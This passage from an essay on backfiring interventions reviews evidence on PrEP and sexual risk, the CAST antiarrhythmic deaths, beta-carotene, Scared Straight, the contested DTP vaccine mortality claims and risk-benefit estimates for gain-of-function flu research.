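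The PROUD study was meant to be a pilot for a trial of 5,000 people. *An analysis of baseline data from the PROUD study* reports that the investigators had expected about 3 HIV infections a year for every 100 people waiting for the pill. *Intimate partner violence, depression, and sexual behaviour* gives the actual rate as 9.0, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 12.8. Twenty people in the waiting group caught HIV, compared with three in the group that started immediately, a reduction of 86%. In October 2014 the trial's steering committee recommended offering everyone the pill, and the larger trial was no longer necessary.

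Some of the men on PrEP seemed to take more risks. About 21% reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of those waiting to start PrEP. But the 86% reduction in HIV infections already includes the effect of this behaviour. Exposure to HIV would have to increase about sevenfold to cancel the remaining benefit.

PrEP doesn't protect against other sexually transmitted infections, so any harm is more likely to appear in the rates of those infections. In PROUD, 57% of the immediate group and 50% of the waiting group had at least one. But the immediate group had more tests, and the difference was small and not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

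Later evidence is less reassuring. Traeger and colleagues (2019) compared infection rates before and after 1,378 people enrolled in PrEPX, an Australian programme. Combined diagnoses of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis rose 41%, from about 70 to 98 per 100 people per year. Much of this was because PrEP users have regular tests, which find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. After adjustment for testing, the increase was 12% (95% confidence interval 2% to 23%). The study had no randomised comparison group, and these infections may have been rising anyway, but some risk compensation is a plausible explanation.

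If PrEP leads to more sexually transmitted infections other than HIV, it harms some partners who aren't taking it, even though it is still a great success against HIV. Most of these other infections are curable, but treating more of them takes more antibiotics, which speeds up drug resistance.

### Heart drugs that increased deaths

PrEP and circumcision could have backfired only through behaviour. Some treatments do so because they create a hazard of their own.

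People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats, and those who get many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed in a preliminary test, so these patients should have benefited if the assumption was right.

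Instead, the investigators had to stop this part of the trial in 1989 because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients taking either drug died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial was blinded, so careless behaviour can't explain the difference. The drugs caused more deaths than they prevented, so the offset share was above 1.

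A doctor could have prescribed these drugs for years without noticing the harm. Heart patients sometimes die suddenly, so each death would have looked as if it were caused by the disease despite treatment. Only a comparison group could show that more patients were dying with the drugs than without them.

The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they changed the entry rules to enrol patients at higher risk, who had more to gain. This part of the trial also ended early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died, compared with 3 of 660 who got a placebo or no treatment.

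The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer treat such patients solely to suppress these extra beats. Cardiologists still use flecainide for some other rhythm problems in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. CAST also became a standard warning against judging a treatment by a "surrogate", a measurement, such as crash-test forces or hard braking, that usually goes along with the outcome people care about.

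### Beta-carotene for smokers

Beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, seemed a promising way to prevent lung cancer. People who ate more fruit and vegetables, or who had more beta-carotene in their blood, were less likely to get the disease.

A Finnish trial, the Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene Cancer Prevention Study, tested whether beta-carotene could prevent lung cancer in 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69. In results published in 1994, 474 of the men who took beta-carotene had developed lung cancer, compared with 402 of those who didn't, an increase of 18%. Total deaths were 8% higher. An American trial, CARET, also found harm, after many researchers had suspected that the Finnish result was due to chance. CARET tested beta-carotene combined with vitamin A in 18,314 smokers, former smokers and men who had worked with asbestos. The investigators stopped it in 1996, almost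 two years early, after finding 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths in the treated group.

Both trials were blinded, so smokers hadn't started smoking more because they felt protected. The earlier studies were probably misleading because people who eat a lot of vegetables are healthier in other ways, or because vegetables contain other useful substances.

In a third trial, 22,071 American doctors, few of them smokers, took beta-carotene or a placebo for about 12 years. Beta-carotene, which had done harm in another population, made no clear difference to cancer or deaths among the doctors. The US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends against taking it to prevent cancer.

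### Scared Straight

Scared Straight programmes take young offenders, or children at risk of offending, to prisons to meet inmates and see how grim life there is, in the hope that fear will deter them from crime. A 1978 documentary about a New Jersey prison made the approach famous.

*'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the randomised trials and concluded that these prison visits increase crime compared with doing nothing. The trials were small and some had serious flaws, so the reviewers repeated the analysis without the weakest ones. The odds of offending were 47% higher among those who had visited a prison when the reviewers excluded a trial with inadequate randomisation, 96% higher when they excluded one that had lost track of many participants, and 68% higher (95% range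 10% to 158%) when they excluded both.

If 40% of similar young people would offend without a prison visit, a 68% increase in the odds means that about 53% offend after one. The lower end of the range would mean 42%, a much smaller increase.

The trials measured offences but not what the teenagers thought, so their results can't show why the effect occurred. Perhaps some teenagers admired the inmates, or got to know other delinquents on the trip.

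Doctors responded quickly to CAST, but governments have been slower to respond to the evidence on Scared Straight. A 2013 version of the review, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, notes that the programmes were still in use despite the research. Television also kept promoting them, and a new American series began in 2011. The slow response is a problem for Hirschman's argument that officials see what went wrong and correct it. A teenager who stays out of trouble after a visit looks like a success, and nobody sees what would have happened without the visit.

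### How often trials find harm

These three cases are famous because they are shocking, so they are weak evidence of how common harm is. Researchers have searched more systematically for "medical reversals", in which a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or using an older treatment.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals in more than 3,000 trials, or about 13%. A review of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 in 1,542 trials, or about 4%, but most of those trials tested new treatments. Of the 495 that tested established ones, about 13% produced a reversal.

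Net harm must be less common than these two figures suggest, because a reversal can be a useless operation or an expensive drug that works no better than a cheap one, as well as a drug that kills people. The trials also don't represent medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test an established practice when they already doubt it, and leading journals tend to favour surprising results.

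Trials are also much better at detecting large harms than small ones. If 3% of untreated patients die, investigators need roughly 400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase like the one in CAST, which had about two and a half times as many deaths with treatment. To have the same chance of detecting a 20% increase, they need about 14,000 in each group. Many trials that "found no benefit" could therefore have missed a small harm or a small benefit. Even if a treatment has no effect, about one trial in 40 will show statistically significant harm by chance.

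### Whether the DTP vaccine increases child deaths

The most consequential recent claim that a protection backfires concerns the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), known as DTP. It comes from the Bandim Health Project, a research group in Guinea-Bissau led by the Danish scientists Peter Aaby and Christine Stabell Benn. They argue that vaccines have "non-specific effects" on other diseases. They say live vaccines, such as the measles vaccine, strengthen children in general, while DTP and other vaccines without live germs make children, especially girls, more likely to die of other causes. The claim about DTP concerns total deaths, so if it is true, the vaccine causes more deaths than it prevents.

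The best-known study is *The Introduction of Diphtheria-Tetanus-Pertussis and Oral Polio Vaccine Among Young Infants* (2017). It used records from the early 1980s, when health workers weighed children every three months and began offering DTP and polio vaccines at those sessions to children aged at least three months. The researchers treated this as a natural experiment because a child's birthday determined whether vaccination came early or late.

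In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, cited this study when he announced that the United States would stop funding Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. WHYY's *RFK Jr. singled out one study to cut funds for global vaccines* reports that the US had promised more than a billion dollars. KFF Health News' *A Danish Couple’s Maverick African Research Finds Its Moment* puts the cut at $2.6 billion and cites Gavi's estimate that it could lead to 1.2 million preventable deaths over five years. If the claim about DTP is wrong, acting on it could do far more harm than most of the backfiring measures described here.

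Kennedy said that vaccinated girls in the study were ten times as likely to die as unvaccinated ones. KFF Health News reports that this figure rests on four deaths among vaccinated girls and one among unvaccinated girls. *Dødelighed ved difteri-tetanus-pertussis-vaccine* (Strøm, 2024), a review by a Danish doctor and journalist who has become a leading critic of the group, gives the uncertainty range for girls as 0.81 to 123, which runs from a modest benefit to an implausibly large harm. Strøm also found in a footnote that 30% of the supposedly unvaccinated children had received DTP or polio vaccine.

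The table compares this study with the group's later work. A ratio above 1 means a higher death rate with DTP.

| Study | Deaths with DTP | Deaths in comparison group | Ratio of death rates (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, ages 3–5 months | 11 | 5 | 5.00 (1.53–16.3) |
| 2018, ages 6–35 months (first of three analyses) | 18 | 5 | 2.01 (0.74–5.41) |
| 2022, early DTP against delayed or no DTP | 16 | 13 | 1.09 (0.44–2.69) |
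| Randomised trial of a booster at 18 months | 30 | 35 | 0.84 (0.52–1.37) |

The second row comes from *Evidence of Increase in Mortality After the Introduction of Diphtheria–Tetanus–Pertussis Vaccine* (Aaby, Mogensen and colleagues, 2018), which concluded that DTP was associated with more deaths, though none of its three main results was statistically significant. The ratios are smaller in the more recent studies, as tends to happen when an early result was partly luck. But even the 2022 study is too small to rule out a doubling of deaths.

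### Which way the bias goes

The strongest evidence on the group's side is a review for the WHO, *Association of BCG, DTP, and measles containing vaccines with childhood mortality* (Higgins, Soares-Weiser and colleagues, 2016). It combined ten observational studies and found 38% more deaths among children who had received DTP, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% fewer to 108% more. Without a study from Papua New Guinea that two referees had doubts about, the increase was 36% and statistically significant.

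Sick children are less likely to be vaccinated, which should make a vaccine look better than it is. A vaccine that looks harmful despite this bias deserves attention, and *Patterns or p values* (Bandim Health Project, 2025) presents the result as surprising partly for this reason. But Higgins and colleagues judged all ten studies to be at high risk of bias, and bias can also make a vaccine look worse than it is. Strøm cites a later analysis of the same evidence that found the harmful effect only in studies from Guinea-Bissau.

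Studies from elsewhere can report suspiciously large benefits. *Non-specific effects of BCG and DTP vaccination on infant mortality* (Quinn, Edmond and colleagues, 2022) followed nearly 55,000 newborns. Among babies who survived their first month, those who had received DTP had a death rate 61% lower in Ghana and 81% lower in Tanzania than those who had not. Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough can't have been causing four-fifths of infant deaths in Tanzania, so most of that difference must have another explanation, such as healthier babies being vaccinated sooner.

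The result for Ghana is also fragile. Only 1% of babies there had missing DTP records, but if all of those babies had received the vaccine at 30 days, the estimate would change from 61% fewer deaths to 56% more. The estimate is this sensitive because babies who die are particularly likely to have incomplete records.

A Danish study of 1.1 million children, which Strøm also describes, shows that such biases can persist even after researchers adjust for them. Children who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after three DTP doses were 17% less likely to go to hospital because of an accident than children who had only the DTP doses. A vaccine can't prevent accidents, so the difference probably arose because more careful parents had their children vaccinated on time and also kept them safer.

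Strøm also argues that child deaths have fallen in Denmark and Guinea-Bissau since DTP was introduced. This is weak evidence for the same reason that Peltzman's national figures were. Better food, clean water and malaria control could have hidden a harmful effect of the vaccine.

### The trial that stayed unpublished

The last row of the table shows the only large randomised test. Between 2005 and 2012, the Bandim group assigned 5,918 children in Guinea-Bissau to receive either polio vaccine with a DTP booster or polio vaccine alone at 18 months. The group had not published the effect on deaths when Strøm drew attention to the trial in 2024. In Sensible Medicine's *The False Narrative of Nonspecific Vaccine Effects*, Strøm called it highly unethical to withhold these results while calling for more studies.

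Aaby and Benn released the trial's results in 2025 as *Randomised trial of not providing booster diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis (DTP) vaccination after measles vaccination*. They found no sign of harm from the booster, either overall or among girls. But only 0.56% of the children died each year, instead of the expected 3%, which was far too few deaths for a precise estimate. The uncertainty range still includes a 37% increase in deaths with the booster.

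Aaby and Benn (2025) object that a booster trial could never have disproved Kennedy's claim, which was about the first doses. They are right, but the trial does count against a related part of their theory that they had set out to test, that DTP given after the measles vaccine is dangerous for girls.

Henrik Støvring, Strøm and two other researchers then re-examined 13 of the group's randomised trials, most of them about other vaccines. Aarhus University's *Randomized trials show no evidence of non-specific vaccine effects* says that only one had shown the effect it was designed to detect, and the group had considered that trial unsuccessful. The 26 articles about these trials contained more than 1,400 statistical analyses. If none of the effects were real, about 70 would still be statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% level. In 23 of 25 articles, the group had highlighted secondary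 findings that supported its theories, and in 22 of those 23 the evidence disappeared after correction for the number of analyses.

The reanalysis was about how the group interprets its data, and Støvring says it doesn't settle whether non-specific effects exist. The Bandim group rejects the reanalysis and, in Bandim Health Project's *Non-Specific effects of Vaccines and Vitamins (NSE)*, accuses the statisticians of taking an old-fashioned approach and trying to discredit its trials. In February 2026 the University of Southern Denmark sent its inquiry into the unpublished DTP data to the national board on research misconduct.

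The group's plans for new trials have also run into trouble. It planned to study the hepatitis B vaccine in Guinea-Bissau, where about one adult in five carries the virus, by withholding the birth dose from half of 14,000 newborns. After protests, it added a placebo and tests to identify infected mothers. Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) records that a Danish dean approved the revised version on October 7. Defector's *The U.S.-Funded Plan To Kill Infants In Africa By Withholding Vaccines* (2026), which openly opposes the trial, reports that police in Guinea-Bissau raided the group's offices later that month and stopped the plan.

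No randomised trial has compared the first DTP doses with no DTP, and most researchers think it would be unethical to run one. Investigators can still vary the order or timing of vaccines, as Higgins and colleagues recommended. Tundra Space's *BCG2-DTP3* lists a Bandim trial, planned to run until 2030, to test whether an extra dose of tuberculosis vaccine, given with the third DTP dose, reduces deaths and hospital admissions among 6,000 children. All of the children get DTP, so the trial won't show whether DTP itself does harm.

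## Gain-of-function research: accident risks, benefits and policy

Research meant to prepare the world for a pandemic could start one if a virus that scientists have made more dangerous escapes from a laboratory. The research would cause this harm directly, as the heart drugs in CAST did, rather than by making people more careless. But no trial can measure the harm, because such an accident would be rare and could affect the whole world at once. Both sides of the debate have had to estimate it from accident records, models and a few disputed cases.

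The dispute began in 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced at a conference in Malta that he had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to study how flu spreads. H5N1 sometimes infects people who handle poultry, and about 60% of those with confirmed infections have died, but it doesn't spread easily from person to person. Doherty and Thomas (2012) explain in *Dangerous for ferrets* that Fouchier had passed the virus from one ferret to the next until it spread between them naturally. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the H1N1 flu virus. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported both teams.

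The scientists wanted to know whether H5N1 could ever spread through the air between people, and which mutations would be a warning sign. Critics feared that the new viruses would escape, or that somebody would use the published methods to make a weapon. The US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) at first wanted the journals to leave out key details. After the teams revised their papers, the board reviewed them in March 2012 and supported publication (NSABB, 2012). Both papers appeared that year.

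### A small part of a large field

Most gain-of-function work could not cause a pandemic, and the leading critics don't want to stop it. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) report that the US government's 2014 pause in funding for some of this work affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on flu and coronaviruses. They strongly support research on dangerous germs in general, but object to creating new ones that are likely both to make people very ill and to spread efficiently. They describe this as a tiny part of the experimental work on infectious disease.

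Other definitions are much wider. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Congress's auditors, counts any research that changes a microbe's traits in a way that could increase human illness or death. That includes research on experimental vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals to protect them from Ebola. The definition matters because someone could cite benefits from the wide category to defend the ferret experiments, or cite the risks of those experiments to attack the whole category.

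### Once in a thousand years or once in 33 billion

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year by multiplying the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control.

The estimate of the yearly chance of a laboratory infection comes from reports by American laboratories that handle especially dangerous germs and toxins. Workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had caught 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. The estimate of the chance that an infection starts a pandemic, 5% to 60%, comes from models of how flu spreads. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of a pandemic of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory, or one pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 years of laboratory work.

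Lipsitch and Inglesby then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected, which comes to between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (The article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a mistake, since it fits neither the inputs nor the final result.) They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year, averaged over all years, including those in which nothing happens.

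They presented this estimate as an illustration for others to challenge, and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. In January 2015, Fouchier challenged it in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* as it applied to his own laboratory, where ten people had access to the viruses.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a worker is infected | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million |
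| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| Yearly chance of a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion |

At the upper ends of their ranges, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier got there in seven steps:

| Change to the estimate | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, and count workers rather than laboratories | 14 |
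| Allow for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Allow for vaccination against H5N1 | 3 |
| Allow for antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Assume that vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
| Allow for quarantine after any exposure | 100 |
| Assume that a virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 |

Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier admitted that nobody had measured how much the cabinets and training helped, and assumed they cut the risk at least tenfold. The factor for quarantine comes from assuming that a quarantined worker meets at most one person over five days, instead of about 100. Without these three numbers, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400, and Fouchier's would be that his laboratory would start a pandemic no more than once in about 330,000 years.

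### Safeguards that fail together

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) accepted that extra precautions should be given some weight but disputed nearly every step of the original paper's argument.

Their best objection is that several of the safeguards work only if somebody notices the accident. A worker who doesn't know about an exposure gets no drugs and doesn't go into quarantine. Fouchier assumed that drugs, quarantine and the vaccine together cut the chance of spread 10,000-fold. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the average reduction is only about ten- to twentyfold, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the unnoticed infections. The same problem of shared weaknesses limits the safeguards in Cappelen and colleagues' argument about AI.

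Some laboratory infections go unnoticed. Investigators have found no direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff took dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. One incident involved anthrax, one Ebola, and one a flu sample accidentally contaminated with bird flu. People in the next laboratory would have had neither an airtight cabinet nor the right vaccine to protect them.

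An estimate as low as Fouchier's upper figure of one in 33 billion also has to account for every other way the virus could get out. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that somebody carried the virus out of the lab, by mistake or on purpose, and a 5% chance that it then spread, the annual risk would be one in 20 million, more than 1,600 times his figure.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had two further objections about the accident records. First, Fouchier started from a rate below one per 70,000 worker-years because none of the reported infections was viral, but seeing no cases doesn't show that the rate is close to zero. By a standard statistical rule, no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15% a year, hardly lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. Second, Fouchier's 70,000 includes everyone with permission to enter the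 laboratories, however little time they spent inside. When Lipsitch and Inglesby used records of hours worked at one NIH institute, they got about one infection per 100 years of full-time work.

They also accused Fouchier of double counting, because many workers in the accident records were already getting vaccines and prompt treatment. They thought a vaccine and drugs together would make an infected person perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

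Their estimate also has weaknesses. It applies the record of all kinds of high-containment laboratories, mostly handling other germs, to a few specialised flu laboratories. Its upper end assumes that a virus can spread like pandemic flu and kill at the rate of H5N1, a combination nobody has seen in people. But their range of inputs at least shows the uncertainty, whereas Fouchier's result depends on multiplying guesses as if the safeguards worked independently of one another.

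### Ferrets on both sides of the argument

Fouchier argued that his viruses were adapted to ferrets and might spread poorly or cause only mild illness in people. If he was right, the research was less risky but also less valuable, since it was meant to show what H5N1 would need to spread among humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that in 2011 he had called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

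They illustrate the trade-off with a hypothetical figure. If only a quarter of the strains that become transmissible in ferrets would be dangerous in people, the risk of an accident falls to a quarter of the original estimate, though by their figures it is still very high. But if health officials watch for the mutations found in the ferret-transmissible strains, three out of four alarms will be false.

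Ferrets seem to be a reasonable guide to how flu spreads in people. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, compared 240 estimates of flu transmission and found that results in ferrets explained 66% of the variation between flu subtypes in people. This makes it harder to dismiss either the danger of the ferret experiments or the relevance of their results to people.

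There is less evidence on how deadly the viruses would be. None of the six ferrets that caught the modified virus through the air died, but with so few animals, the true death rate could still be as high as 46%. All six ferrets given a large dose of it directly into the windpipe died, as did ferrets given the natural virus the same way.

### The Gryphon assessment

Meanwhile, NIH had given the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract for a fuller study. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* describes the 1,001-page result. Gryphon mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones instead of trying to calculate the absolute risk.

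Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the advisory board that the risk depends heavily on which trait scientists change. Natural bird flu can't spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic, so making it more transmissible adds a lot of risk, and no other change to it adds any. A flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of patients would be more dangerous than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits would be less dangerous than the 1918 flu, which laboratories already study.

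Gryphon also looked at theft. A stolen virus would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, because it could infect members of the public, whom nobody is monitoring. One theft every 50 to 200 years would be as dangerous as all the accidents combined. For flu, however, Gryphon found little remaining risk from publishing more methods, because scientists had already published the dangerous ones. A ban on further work can't undo any harm from those publications.

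When Gryphon attempted an absolute estimate, it had almost no data. Its researchers knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, so they assumed that three had gone undetected. On that assumption, those laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, doubts that there were really no infections, because a worker who caught ordinary flu in the laboratory might not feel ill, or would probably assume it came from a child or a colleague.

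Klotz used Gryphon's figures to estimate that a laboratory working on transmissible bird flu with the precautions used for SARS has about a one in 5.6 million chance of causing a pandemic each year. If such a pandemic infected a quarter of the world's population and killed 5% of those infected, 90 million people would die, so the expected toll is about 16 deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz argues that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year.

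He also thinks the true figure could be 50 times higher, because Gryphon assumed that only 2% of infected workers would start a local outbreak and that only some of those outbreaks would become pandemics. He is wrong to call the first step unnecessary, since a virus must spread locally before it can cause a pandemic, but 2% may well be too low for workers who don't know they are infected.

### What the accident record can show

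Fouchier notes that nobody had recorded a laboratory infection in a decade of flu transmission studies, or a release in more than a century of flu research. That record is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed an infection or release. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* describes one of the few attempts to check for infections. Investigators tested German laboratory workers who might have caught H2N2, the type of flu that caused the 1957 pandemic, and found no infections. They tested too few people to conclude more than that the risk was probably low.

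Other viruses have escaped. Lipsitch and Inglesby list accidental infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom. In 2004, SARS spread from a laboratory in Beijing to people who had never worked there, and one person died. *Aerosolized avian influenza virus by laboratory manipulations* reports that bacterial infections in laboratories have fallen dramatically over the decades and that the relative frequency of viral ones has risen by 60%. If "relative frequency" means the share of all laboratory infections, part of the rise may reflect the fall in bacterial infections.

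None of the sources that GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely come from gain-of-function research of concern. But so little of this research has been done that we would expect no confirmed cases even if the critics were right. Klotz guessed that ten laboratories might work on transmissible bird flu for ten years. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, the chance of no infections in that time would be 82%.

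### The 1977 flu and COVID-19

Two pandemics might tell us more if anyone could establish where they came from.

In 1977 an H1N1 flu virus spread around the world after nobody had seen it for about 20 years. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950. A flu virus spreading between people all that time would have changed a lot, so many scientists think it had been in a freezer and got out through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Fouchier replies that we don't know what happened, and that researchers at the time worked with limited containment and deliberately gave people live flu viruses.

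If research did cause the 1977 flu, then a virus from a laboratory or a trial has already started a pandemic, and flu research doesn't have a clean safety record. That would also support Gryphon's finding that work on seasonal flu is dangerous only with strains that haven't circulated recently, to which many people have no immunity. But nobody had made the 1977 virus more dangerous, so the outbreak would be evidence against keeping and using old strains carelessly, not against adding new traits to viruses. Modern containment might also have stopped it.

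The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Many of the first known patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and Wuhan also has a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. GAO cites a 2023 article that considered both a natural origin and a laboratory accident plausible, and a 2024 report by a committee of the House of Representatives that raised the possibility of an accident involving gain-of-function research. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, one thought such research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", another thought a laboratory accident was possible, and the other six didn't attribute any pandemic to gain-of-function research. In early 2025, US intelligence agencies were also divided, and most had low confidence in their conclusions.

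The virus could have originated in at least three ways, though people often consider only two, nature or a laboratory. It may have passed from animals to people outside any laboratory, researchers may have collected a natural virus and then let it escape, or they may have altered the virus before it escaped. Only the third would be an accident with gain-of-function research. The second would be a reason for more care in collecting and storing wild viruses, but a ban on altering them would not have prevented it.

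If researchers altered the virus that causes COVID-19, gain-of-function research has almost certainly done more harm than good so far. Governments have reported more than 7 million COVID-19 deaths, and nobody has shown that research of concern has saved anything like that many people. Even a 1% chance that it caused the pandemic would mean an expected 70,000 deaths. But net harm from past research wouldn't show that the next project, in a better laboratory and on another virus, would also do net harm.

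A natural origin for COVID-19 wouldn't show that the research is safe either, only that the worst suspected accident never happened. It would also raise the question of how much the research helps, because studies in 2013 and 2015 had shown that bat coronaviruses could infect human cells, and the world was still badly unprepared in 2020.

### What the research has achieved

GAO found that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge. Seven of its eight experts agreed, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. GAO found no broad agreement on how far the research had led directly to vaccines and treatments, and the experts split four to four on that question. GAO didn't choose the experts to be representative, so the split shows that informed people disagree but not how many specialists hold each view.

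The ferret experiments are the clearest scientific result that defenders of gain-of-function research can cite. Some experts had doubted that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, and the experiments showed that a few mutations were enough. No safer experiment could have settled this so directly. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that sensible governments were already preparing for an H5N1 pandemic, and some were stockpiling vaccines. They saw no sign that the experiments had changed those plans.

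Defenders also say the results help health officials decide which animal viruses to worry about. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret studies had identified. They also used such mutations to judge the threat from H7N9, another type of bird flu. The question is relevant again because H5N1 has spread to American dairy cattle. By December 2025, 41 people had confirmed infections linked to dairy herds. Researchers are examining that strain for changes that could help it spread between people.

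Critics answer that nobody knows whether acting on these mutations has improved any decision, because no one has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began. A mutation's effect also depends on the rest of the virus. The mutation E627K appeared repeatedly in the ferret work but was absent from the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic, so officials who relied on it could have dismissed that virus as less dangerous. When Fouchier's own laboratory added E627K to the 2009 virus, the mutation changed neither how well the virus spread nor how ill it made animals.

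Whether gain-of-function research helped develop COVID-19 vaccines depends on how the term is defined. One of GAO's experts said researchers had used it to produce the virus quickly in cell cultures, so they could test whether a vaccine worked. Another replied that scientists develop vaccines and drugs against threats they find in nature, not against viruses they have made in a laboratory. Both could be right, because growing a virus to test a vaccine is very different from making bird flu spread through the air.

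Casagrande's summary separates some of these activities:

| Change to a flu virus | Added risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu spreads better between mammals | Large | Helps choose which viruses to prepare for, but other data contribute more |
| Virus grows better in eggs or cells | A higher chance of infecting a worker, but only at levels that researchers have little reason to pursue | The only way to improve vaccine production soon |
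| Virus resists a drug | More deaths, but only in rich countries with large drug stockpiles | Essential for developing and approving new drugs |

The work that worries critics most therefore has less well-established benefits than some other gain-of-function research. Making bird flu more transmissible adds the most risk, and Gryphon found the data from such work particularly helpful mainly when a virus first emerges and officials know little else about it.

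Critics such as Lipsitch and Inglesby also argue that risky experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as safer flu research, better surveillance or vaccines that work against many strains, rather than with doing nothing. Defenders sometimes answer that basic research brings benefits nobody can foresee, but this is equally true of the safer research.

### How many lives would it have to save?

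The research does net good if it saves more lives than it is expected to cost. The three estimates set very different targets:

| Estimate | Yearly chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic | Expected deaths per laboratory per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 to 1.4 million |
| Klotz, using Gryphon's figures | 1 in 5.6 million | 16 |
| Fouchier | Below 1 in 33 billion | Below 0.05, even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people |

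Fouchier says that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. If each killed 3 million people, the average would be 100,000 deaths a year. If the work of ten laboratories reduced this by 1%, it would save 1,000 lives a year, or 100 per laboratory. That is far more than the expected deaths from accidents on Klotz's main estimate, but far fewer than on Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest one. Klotz says the risk could be 50 times higher than his main estimate. In that case, the expected toll would be about 820 deaths a year per laboratory, and the research would again do net harm.

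The 1% is an assumption, and defenders of the research would need to support it more than any other number. It should also include only the lives that safer research couldn't have saved at the same cost.

### From a pause to a ban

American policy has changed five times since 2014, and the evidence mattered much more in some of these changes than in others.

The first pause in the transmission experiments was voluntary. Flu researchers stopped them in early 2012 and resumed a year later. Twenty-two virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* in 2013, saying they wanted to extend such work to H7N9 (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014, *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*).

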